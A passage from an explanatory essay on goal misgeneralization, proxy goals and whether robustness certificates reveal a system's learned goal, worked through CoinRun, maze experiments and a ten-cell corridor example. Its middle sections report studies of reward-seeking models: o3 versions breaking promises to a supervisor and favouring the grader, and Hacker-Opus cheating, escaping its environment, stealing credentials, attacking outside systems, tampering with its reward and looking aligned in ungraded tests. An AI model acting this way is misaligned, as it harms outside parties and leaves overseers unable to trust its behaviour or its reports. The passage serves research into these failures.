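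The theorem also requires that people react only to the current model, not to last month's forecasts. The loss must have a minimum curvature, which the training losses of neural networks generally lack. Even when these conditions hold, a stable model is not necessarily a good one. For example, the clinic's forecast may come true because patients who needed a doctor stayed at home.

A single opponent who plays to win may have no finite sensitivity. Suppose a program shows heads with probability θ, and its opponent wins by naming the same side. The opponent's best reply is always heads at θ = 0.51 and always tails at θ = 0.49. A change of 0.02 in θ reverses the reply, so s is at least 50, and it grows without limit as the two values approach one half. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go were also a form of repeated retraining. Without a known sensitivity, there was no reason to expect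 them to settle, and a newly trained attacker still beat the final network.

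## Goals that coincide in training and separate in deployment

A system can learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing if that goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour throughout training. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from its user's past choices. It scores each flight by weighting the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night. The user's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. The assistant learns weights of 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive night flights. The table shows one of the two past choices it learned from.

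| Flight | Price | Stops | Night | Score with the user's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight she booked, and both match her other past choice. She put up with a night flight to avoid a stop, and her choices fit either view of prices and night flights. Suppose the assistant must then choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight at a price of 4 and a night flight at a price of 9. The user's weights give scores of −4 and −12, while the assistant's give 4 and 11, so it books the night flight, which she would like less.

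### Distinguishing situations

A *proxy goal* is one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but not in all situations. A *distinguishing situation* is one in which pursuing the proxy goal serves the intended goal poorly, such as the choice between the two non-stop flights.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this precise by classifying levels. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if

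V(π) < V_max − C for at least one policy π that is best for the proxy goal

Here V(π) is the policy's expected return under the intended goal, V_max is the highest such return any policy can get in that level, and C sets how large the shortfall must be.

In one of the paper's environments, a mouse should reach a piece of cheese. The proxy goal gives one point the first time the mouse reaches the top-left corner and nothing after that. Suppose the cheese is 10 steps away in another direction and the discount factor is 0.99, so the best possible return under the intended goal is about 0.90. After reaching the corner, one policy might stop there and get nothing under the intended goal, while another, equally good by the proxy goal, might go on to the cheese, arrive at step 30 and get 0.74. The level is therefore C-distinguishing for any C below 0.90, although the second policy loses only 0.16.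 The paper's full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing" because the definition classifies levels and does not predict what a particular mouse will do. If the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, the mouse collects it under either goal, and the level is non-distinguishing.

In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, proxy-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training distribution and a larger share β of the deployment distribution. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

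A small α hides the problem because training rewards average performance. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average training return is within α of the best possible. With α = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.001, which is easy to miss. If β is 0.9 and the policy loses 0.9 in each distinguishing level, the shortfall in deployment is 0.81. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study training for minimax regret, a worst-case alternative that a later section takes up.)

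### Why distance does not enter the definition

These definitions don't depend on how far an input has moved. In the mouse's environment, an observation is a grid of 15 by 15 squares with several yes-or-no entries per square. If one entry per square records whether the cheese is there, moving the cheese changes exactly two entries, so the L2 distance is about 1.4 whether it moves by one square or across the maze. This small change separates the two goals. Rebuilding the walls while leaving the cheese in the corner can change dozens of entries, but the level stays non-distinguishing.

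When α is above zero, a shift can meet all five conditions for a bounded perturbation and still expose a wrong goal. Suppose one training maze in a thousand has the cheese away from the corner, and every deployment maze is a copy of one of these. The distance between each deployment maze and its training match is zero, the right route is the same, and the developers can know all this in advance. An invariance certificate would correctly guarantee that the mouse acts as it did in the matching training maze, where it went to the corner instead of the cheese.

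### The coin

In their main experiments, Langosco and colleagues used training levels with no distinguishing situations, so α was 0. In CoinRun, the platform game described earlier, the coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned reward. The agents trained on 100,000 generated levels whose layouts varied widely, but the coin's position never changed.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agent. After training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, it found coins anywhere in the level. Neither result gives a general rule for how much variety is enough. In two of the three environments that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from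 the intended one. In the third, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough.

The agent's exact proxy goal is also hard to identify, because "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" coincide in every normal level. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it continued through, which fits "move right". However, the training method uses a second network, the *critic*, to estimate future reward, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin from the same rewards.

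It is less clear how far the agent ignored the coin. In Shah and colleagues' version, the original agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it seems to have hit coins only by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, which suggests that the coin influenced it somewhat.

To compare this shift with a bounded perturbation, we can pair a frame that shows a coin on a ledge with the same frame without the coin, as it would have looked in training. The right response in training was to run on, but now it is to climb up to the ledge, so the shift fails the condition that the right response stays the same. The level itself has also changed, not only the image of it. Developers could address this second problem by stating in advance where coins may appear, but running on would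 still be the wrong response.

### How many pixels a coin changes

The frame may also be too far from its training counterpart. The figures below are estimates that assume a colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels, a coin of about 5 by 5 pixels, and an average difference of 0.5 between the coin's colour values and the background's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Estimated change when a coin appears | Radius for comparison |
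|---|---|---|
| L0 | 25 of 4,096 pixels | 1 pixel, where the VGG16 verification tasks start |
| L2 | 4.3 | 0.64, the smoothing example with σ = 0.5 |
| L∞ | at least 0.5 | 0.03, the common radius of 8/255 |

If the coin's old and new positions are both in view, about 50 pixels change and the L2 distance rises to about 6.1. By any of the three measures, moving the coin is a change well outside the usual perturbation sets, and would remain so unless the assumptions were badly wrong. A coin half as wide would still produce an L2 change of about 2. The gap is even wider for the game-playing agents in CROP, where σ was often 0.1 or less.

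A radius large enough to cover the coin would make things worse, because the certificate would then guarantee that the agent takes the same action with the coin as without it, which means running past the coin.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues' first maze experiment resembles the mouse experiment above, except that the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When they moved it, the agent still went to that corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Moving the cheese changes the state of the world and, as in CoinRun, the correct response, because the correct turn at a junction now depends on where the cheese is.

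The second maze experiment removed position as a cue by training the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between the shape and the colour of its training target. In 102 trials, not counting mazes where the route to the gem ran through the red line, the agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time.

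As Langosco and colleagues point out, this counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines. The training rewards fit "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" equally well, so the choice of paired input also depends on the intended goal. If the designers wanted the agent to reach lines, the natural training maze to pair with a test maze has a yellow line where the red one is, and the right response is the same in both. If they wanted it to reach yellow things, the paired maze has a yellow line in place of the gem. Either way, the distance condition fails at ordinary pixel radii. Pure yellow and pure red differ by the full range in the green channel, an L∞ change of 1, and the test maze also contains an object that the training maze lacks.

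In the keys-and-chests experiment, the test mazes contained the same kinds of objects as the training mazes, but in different proportions. The agent collected keys, each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen.

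The rules, objects and actions were the same, and only the numbers of keys and chests had changed. But this creates situations that never occur in training. Opening a chest uses up one key, so a maze that starts with six chests and three keys always has more chests than keys left. In a test maze with three chests and six keys, an agent already carrying three keys should go to the chests, whereas in training it was always worth picking up another key. Turning the training maze into the test maze means replacing three chests with keys, which is again a large change in pixels.

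Two goals can separate just because an episode runs longer. In a game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes learned to concentrate on shields. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. The agent's own actions had removed the need for shields, without any change to the level's design. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes, since both had encountered situations without monsters during training.

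### Checking that the behaviour is goal-directed

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their formal definition distinguishes a wrong goal from incompetence. They generated routes on a 20-by-20 grid and calculated the definition's two probabilities, p_agent and p_device, for each route. The table gives the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

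| Route | Goal-directed | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target's new position | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| Straight to the target's old position | 14.1 | 30 |
| Random wandering from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 |

The calculation identifies the wandering route as a capability failure. It rates the routes to the old and new positions much the same, because both are purposeful. Only the reward in the new setting shows which is wrong. Langosco and colleagues add that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so it would be hard to apply to a language model.

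### Preferences that training did not fix

Each of these experiments shows one choice between two goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined many more such choices. They trained 298 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession, and some mazes also contained a worthless distractor. They then tested each agent in 276 environments, one for each possible pair of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

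Training had not determined what an agent should do when it met, say, a blue cross and a red ring. Its choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young analysed the 108 agents that had trained without distractors. They gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A one-point lead in score therefore means that the agents choose A 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although the rewards did not require this.

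Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on one object and then on another still placed some value on the first object's features, even if the second object lacked them. The agent came to place more value on features that both objects shared, which limited how much it learned to value the second object's new features.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on the object raises those values until the sum reaches a fixed target. In a simplified version, every feature's value starts at 0, all features are equally easy to learn, and the target is 2.

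| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the second stage, the red ring is already worth 1, so training adds only half a point each to "red" and "ring". The agent does its latest task well, but if it meets both a red ring and a red cross, it will usually go to the cross, its earlier goal. Training in the opposite order reverses this preference.

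The full model also lets some features be easier to learn than others and training on one feature affect another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order has a real effect but explains little of the variation. All the agents used the same type of network and training method, and each training history produced only one agent.

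The results make it harder to judge a system by its latest training data, because two agents can train on the same final distribution, with the same α, and still choose differently in a distinguishing situation because of what they learned before. There is also no simple rule for which cue an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than colour, while Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour.

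### What users want and what a grader rewards

Language models can pick up a proxy goal from a few examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten arithmetic expressions, each with two unknowns, such as "j + o − 6". In each example, the computer asked for the missing values and then gave the answer. When the researchers asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded, "What's 6?" It had apparently picked up the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The new expression differs from the examples by only a few characters, but it has no unknowns, so the right response is to answer without asking anything.

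A more consequential pair of goals comes from reinforcement learning, where a *grader*, which may be a program or another model, scores the model's work during training. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to serve users and a model that tries to satisfy the grader behave alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a way to tell them apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

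Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be a poor test, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise it as a test. The researchers changed the model's beliefs by further training instead:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which describe a world where the grader rewards one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
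2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured the difference in behaviour.

The documents need to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and the users'. If they described only the grader's preference, a model might infer that users share it and follow it for the users' sake, as Højmark and colleagues saw in early experiments. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

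One task tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to complete the task. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version | Documents describe a grader that rewards completion | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
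|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty in the first column and completion in the second. The late version followed the grader in both. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

The researchers also tested four versions from the same training run on harmless points of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and a fictional EU law. This counts against the idea that later versions simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have strengthened every preference.

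Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests. For one point of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating one. The same comparison with Kimi K2.5 gave gaps of 2 and 15 points. The method was less successful with a model trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training, but the result leaves some doubt about how well the method can tell whether a model favours users or graders.

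The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. The versions tested had not been through safety training and were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents also needed many rounds of adjustment before they worked, so finding no effect in another model would be hard to interpret.

Both copies received identical prompts, so the distance between their inputs was zero. The difference was inside the network, which means these results can't be described as the effect of a perturbed input. A certificate for the original model would cover neither copy, because further training had changed the weights.

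### Why more varied training may not help

Randomizing the coin's position worked because the reward in the new levels favoured the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that developers can rely on the reward to favour the intended goal in distinguishing levels. This assumption fails when the proxy goal is the grader's approval.

If the grader judges every training task correctly, serving users and pleasing the grader require the same behaviour in all of them, and α is 0. The developers can raise α only by adding tasks where the grader is wrong, but those tasks reward the model for pleasing the grader and so strengthen the proxy goal. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that widening the range of tasks may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader gets a high reward and training therefore doesn't penalise it.

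Even with a perfect grader, the model could still go wrong where nobody is grading, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter account on OpenAI's blog, points out. In the terms of the definition above, every policy is then equally good by the proxy goal, including policies that do badly by users. Such a situation is distinguishing, but the proxy goal does not indicate what the model will do. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* raises the same concern about a model that behaves well only because it has learned that the grader wants good behaviour.

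### A model that trained where cheating worked

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic study one such model, Hacker-Opus. It is the size of Anthropic's Opus models, and they trained it on 80 real training environments that they knew allowed cheating. They consider it a plausible example of what ordinary training might produce if a developer did little to prevent reward hacking.

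The model learned to cheat, and it did much worse things in simulations. In cybersecurity exercises, it left its assigned environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It would also tamper with its own reward. Its written reasoning during these actions expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

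The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no way to gain a high reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. They conclude that it is very hard to recognise this model as misaligned from ordinary behavioural tests. A developer who relied on tests without a visible grader would have wrongly expected the model to behave well in a scored exercise.

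Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the same simulations. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent real incidents. The comparison supports this, but on its own it cannot separate the effect of the flaws in the environments from that of so much additional reinforcement learning.

Unlike moving the coin, the shift that exposed Hacker-Opus leaves the right response unchanged, because adding a scoring program to a task does not make it right to attack outsiders. Developers want a certificate that the model never attacks outsiders, with or without signs of a grader. But nobody can list in advance everything a model might take as a sign of a grader, and the certificate would be false for Hacker-Opus because its behaviour did depend on such signs.

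"Satisfy the grader" is also only one possible description of what such a model has learned. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several neighbouring motivations are at least as plausible as a concern for reward itself, and that their risks differ. As with the permeable wall, we could distinguish these motivations only with a new test in which they lead to different behaviour.

### Wrong goal or wrong reward

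These language models are cases of goal misgeneralization if the reward they received was right, and of goal misspecification otherwise. Langosco and colleagues propose testing this by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. The behaviour scores poorly if the system misgeneralized and well if the reward was flawed.

The coin agent clearly passes this test for goal misgeneralization, since running past the coin earns no reward. Hacker-Opus looks mainly like the product of a flawed reward, because its training environments rewarded cheating, and stealing an answer key would probably score well under the same kind of grader. But the flawed reward does not fully determine how far the cheating spreads. The environments rewarded particular exploits, and the model generalized from these to attacks on outside systems, while behaving well where it detected no grader.

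The o3 versions are harder to classify. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. One explanation is that training rewarded finishing tasks regardless of such promises, which would be a flaw in the reward. Another is that the grader judged the tasks correctly but the model learned to seek approval in general, which would be goal misgeneralization. The experiment measures the model's sensitivity to the grader but does not show where that sensitivity came from.

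Even when the training procedure is known, the reason for a model's behavior can remain unclear. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues first suggest that its training contained few harmful requests, so the goal "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all the feedback. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One of the model's developers guessed that their ratings of such answers were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

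These two problems have different remedies. If the reward is right but the training situations are too uniform, developers can add situations that distinguish the goals, as they did with the coin. If the reward is wrong in those situations, they have to correct it first, because training on them would reinforce the wrong goal.

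## Is a robustness certificate evidence about a system's goal?

When two goals call for the same behaviour in training, good behaviour there cannot show which of them a system has learned. A robustness certificate covers inputs that never occurred in training, so it may seem to supply the missing evidence. The argument for this has four premises:

1. If a system has learned a wrong goal, it will behave badly under some deployment shift.
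2. The certificate rules out failure under a whole set of shifts.
3. The shifts that would reveal the wrong goal are in that set.
4. A policy with the wrong goal would violate the certified property under those shifts.

If all four are true, a certified system does not have the wrong goal.

The first premise needs only a small qualification. A wrong goal that never led to bad behaviour would hardly matter, but under the definitions of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a system may pursue a proxy goal in a distinguishing situation and still happen to serve the intended one. The second premise is the theorem, provided that "failure" means only a violation of the certified property. The other two premises are doubtful, and a very small environment is enough to test them.

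### A corridor with ten cells

An agent starts in cell 5 of a corridor whose cells are numbered 1 to 10 from left to right. At each step it moves one cell left or right. It earns one point if it reaches a coin within five steps. In training the coin is always in cell 10, five steps away.

The agent observes two *one-hot vectors*, each a list of nine 0s and a single 1. One vector marks the agent's cell and the other marks the coin's.

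Two policies earn the point every time in training. The *coin-seeker* moves towards the coin. The *always-right policy* moves right whatever it observes. They act differently only when the coin is to the agent's left.

Suppose someone moves the coin to cell 3. In the coin's list, entry 10 falls from 1 to 0 and entry 3 rises from 0 to 1, so the L2 distance between the two observations is

√(1² + 1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

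The distance is the same whether the coin moves to cell 9 or cell 1. Any radius that includes the move to cell 9 also includes the move to cell 3, which reverses the right response, while the move to cell 9 leaves it unchanged.

The always-right policy has an unlimited invariance radius because its action does not depend on its input. The coin-seeker's radius is limited. Let r be its radius when the coin is in cell 10 and r′ its radius when the coin is in cell 3. It moves right at every observation within r of the first and left at every observation within r′ of the second. If r + r′ were greater than 1.41, some observation would be within both radii, and the policy would have to move both ways there. Therefore

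r + r′ ≤ 1.41

For example, the two radii cannot be 0.9 and 0.6. An observation with 0.4 in entry 10 and 0.6 in entry 3 is 0.85 from the first observation and 0.57 from the second, so it would be within both radii.

A coin-seeker that treats every blurred observation like the nearest real one has a radius of about 0.71 at each real observation. Another coin-seeker could have a radius close to 1.41 at the training observation if its radius with the coin in cell 3 were close to zero.

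### Three certificates for the same agent

Both policies can have an invariance certificate at the training observation with a radius below 1.41. The corridor can produce only one observation in the perturbation set, the original. The others are blurred mixtures, such as a coin partly in cell 10 and partly in cell 3. The shift that would distinguish the policies is outside the set, so the third premise is false.

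If the radius is above 1.41, the set includes the observation with the coin in cell 3, so the third premise is true. But the certified property is now that the agent moves right even for that observation. The always-right policy has this property and the coin-seeker cannot, which is the reverse of the fourth premise. Such a certificate proves that the agent in cell 5 ignores the coin's position. Changing both the agent's and the coin's positions changes four entries, so a certificate with a radius of 2 would cover every combination of positions and prove that the agent moves right in all of them.

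Only a different kind of certificate is evidence for the coin-seeker. It guarantees that the agent earns its point whichever cell in the corridor the coin has actually moved to. The coin-seeker meets this guarantee because no cell is more than five steps from the start. The always-right policy fails because it misses the coin in cells 1 to 4. The developers can try every position in this corridor, but a larger environment would require a proof.

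Even this certificate rules out policies that ignore the coin only if the step limit is low enough. With five steps, no such policy can pass, because reaching cell 10 takes all five. With 13 steps, the agent could walk left to cell 1 and then right to cell 10, collecting the coin wherever it was. The certificate also doesn't distinguish the goal "reach the coin" from "reach whatever the second list marks". If the software later marked a key in that list, an agent with the second goal would fetch the key.

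### Certified reward when only the observation changes

In most return certificates, including those of Wu and colleagues, the perturbation affects only the observation, and the reward still depends on the true state. This limits what they show about goals, although a return certificate sounds closer to a guarantee about goals than an invariance certificate does.

In the corridor, the coin stays in cell 10, but a faulty sensor may show it elsewhere. The always-right policy earns its point whatever the sensor shows, so its certified return is 1 at every radius. At a radius of 1.41 or more, the sensor may show the coin in cell 3. The coin-seeker then walks left and earns nothing. A return certificate under perturbed observations therefore also favours the always-right policy.

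The difference appears at smaller perturbations too. Suppose each policy plays 10,000 episodes with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on its observations. The always-right policy succeeds every time, so its true success rate is above 0.9995 with 99% confidence. The noise sometimes misleads the coin-seeker, and the lower bound on its success rate is 0.99. Against an attacker with a budget of 2σ per episode, Kumar and colleagues' formula guarantees a success rate of 0.90 for the always-right policy and 0.63 for the coin-seeker.

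Safety certificates have the same bias if the danger is on the left. Suppose cell 1 contains a pit, and the developers try to certify that no perturbed observation can lead the agent into it. The always-right policy passes at any radius because it never moves left, but the coin-seeker may fail because a false reading could draw it into the pit.

Some experiments suggest that using less information makes policies more robust. In *Robust Predictable Control* (2021), policies that used fewer bits of information from each observation withstood larger adversarial perturbations. The always-right policy uses no information from its observations. But the compressed policies also performed better with heavier robots and more slippery surfaces, so ignoring information is a fault only when the correct response depends on it.

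Training for a higher certified return may or may not encourage this fault. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) presents a method for such training and reports higher certified returns than its baselines on games including Pong. In Pong, the ball goes everywhere during training, so an agent that ignores it loses. In the corridor, nothing in training penalises an agent for ignoring the coin, and a higher certified return is a reason to suspect that the agent ignores it.

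### Putting the evidence into numbers

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Here it is

LR = P(certificate | coin-seeker) / P(certificate | always-right)

where P(certificate | coin-seeker) is the share of coin-seeking agents that would obtain the certificate, among those that the training method might produce. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by LR gives the odds after it. A ratio above 1 favours the coin-seeker, and a ratio below 1 favours the always-right policy.

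The table assumes that the two policies were equally likely beforehand. It also assumes that half of all coin-seekers have an invariance radius of at least 0.5 at the training observation, and that a tenth have a radius of at least 1. The other entries follow from the corridor's geometry.

| Certificate | Coin-seekers that pass | Always-right policies that pass | LR | Chance of a coin-seeker afterwards |
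|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action, radius 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Same action, radius 1 | 10% | 100% | 0.1 | 9% |
| Same action, radius 1.5 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Full reward, observations perturbed by up to 1.5 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Full reward, coin really moved to any cell | 100% | 0% | unlimited | 100% |

The always-right policy passes every test in which only the observation changes, so the ratio for such a test cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if every coin-seeker also passes, and then the certificate is not evidence for either policy. The 100% in the last row holds only because the table considers just two policies.

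Selecting for large certified radii can make a developer more likely to choose an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose a developer trains 100 agents, of which 90 seek the coin and 10 always move right. An agent picked at random has a 90% chance of being a coin-seeker, but the agent with the largest certified radius is certain to be one that always moves right, because no perturbation changes its action. Similarly, in the theoretical model of Tramèr and colleagues, a classifier that uses only a misleading feature can score well under perturbations large enough to change the correct label.

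The developers could instead place the coin in cell 3, watch the agent move left, and certify that action within a radius of 0.5. The test run alone rules out the always-right policy. The certificate adds that the agent also moves left when the observation is slightly altered. The evidence about the goal comes from testing the agent in a situation where a coin-seeking policy and the always-right policy would act differently.

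Real agents with wrong goals are rarely as simple as the always-right policy. The agent in CoinRun had to see obstacles to jump over them, so some perturbations would have disrupted its behavior too. Its chance of passing a certificate would then be below 100%, and the likelihood ratio could be above or below 1, depending on whether the cues for the intended goal are easier or harder to disturb than the cues for the proxy. This varies by task.

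### Goal-environment ambiguity

The corridor is an instance of a general result. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines S as the set of distributions available for training, U as the training objective and V as some other objective.

- Training is *ambiguous* between U and V if, on every distribution in S, the same policies are best for both.
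- V is *substantially divergent* from U if, on some distribution, every policy that is best for V does very badly by U.
- An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if it follows a best policy on each of them.

Suppose that a training method might produce any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to U, and that training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V. Then the method might produce an agent that pursues V, and does very badly by U, on distributions outside S. The proof is short:

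1. Consider an agent that follows a best policy for V on every distribution.
2. On the distributions in S, its policies are also best for U, because training is ambiguous.
3. The training method might therefore produce this agent.
4. On a distribution where the two objectives diverge, the agent does very badly by U, although it is fully capable of pursuing V.

In the corridor, goal U is to reach the coin within five steps, and goal V is to reach cell 10 within five steps. When the coin is in cell 10, moving right is best for both goals. When the coin is in cell 3, reaching cell 10 takes all five steps, so every policy that is best for V misses the coin.

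The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the ambiguity is exact, so a single training distribution with the coin in cell 3 would remove it. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough in practice, because training can leave a small shortfall uncorrected.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the training method is indifferent between capable agents. Real methods have tendencies, such as the reliance on shape over colour that Brown and Young found. The result therefore shows that a wrong goal is possible, but not how probable it is. It also assumes perfect capability on the training distributions and does not quantify "very badly". Unlike some of the paper's other theorems, this one does not require that the agent's decisions affect only its reward, which matters here because an agent in a corridor changes its own position.

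Discarding every agent that fails a robustness certificate does not avoid the result if the certificate perturbs only the observation. The theorem would no longer apply as stated, because the method could no longer produce just any capable agent. But the proof requires only that one agent with the wrong goal remain possible, and the always-right policy passes every such certificate. Adding these perturbations to training does not help either, because the coin is still in cell 10 and moving right is still the best policy for both objectives. Training with the coin in other cells would remove the ambiguity between these two goals, though perhaps not between others.

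Friedl and colleagues use the result to study honesty. In one example, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts, which are all right on the training examples. The agent could fit those examples equally well by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would conclude. The two rules give different answers when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. An indifferent training method might produce an agent that follows the second rule, even though all the feedback was right.

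Suppose the developers certify that renaming the variables in a program does not change the agent's verdict. Renaming does not change whether the code is correct, and it should not change the engineer's verdict either. Both kinds of agent could therefore pass, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

### Whether robust training favours the cues people use

The corridor example may be too pessimistic about real networks. Robust training might steer them towards the features that people use, which would make a robust agent more likely to have learned what its designers intended. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) supports this with an experiment on image classifiers. In robust classifiers, the pixels whose change would most affect the result lined up well with features that people find relevant, much more so than in ordinary classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior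 for Learned Representations* (2019) describes robust training as a "human prior" on the features that a network can learn.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric reason to expect a connection. The paper considers all the images that a network assigns to one class, such as "cat", with over 90% confidence, and estimates the set's dimension, meaning the number of independent directions it extends in. For an ordinary classifier of small photographs, the dimension is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for natural photographs of one class it is about 20 or less. The network's "cats" nearly fill the space of images, so every picture of a dog is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those with lower dimensions were more robust. Yet even the most robust networks had dimensions far above that of natural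 photographs, and only the few classes that came near it showed any resemblance to human perception.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, which compares people with four classifiers that had been among the most robust for large photographs. The researchers used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of the classifiers confidently choose different categories. Sixty people then chose between the same two categories. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to set it against another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

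The four classifiers' agreement with participants had to average about 50%, because when two classifiers choose different categories and a person picks one of the two, exactly one classifier agrees with the person. The informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others, whereas a classifier with human-like categories would have. In a comparison without this limitation, seventeen robust models that played no part in making the pictures agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people usually agreed with the robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Robust training thus seems to bring networks closer to human perception, but not all the way.

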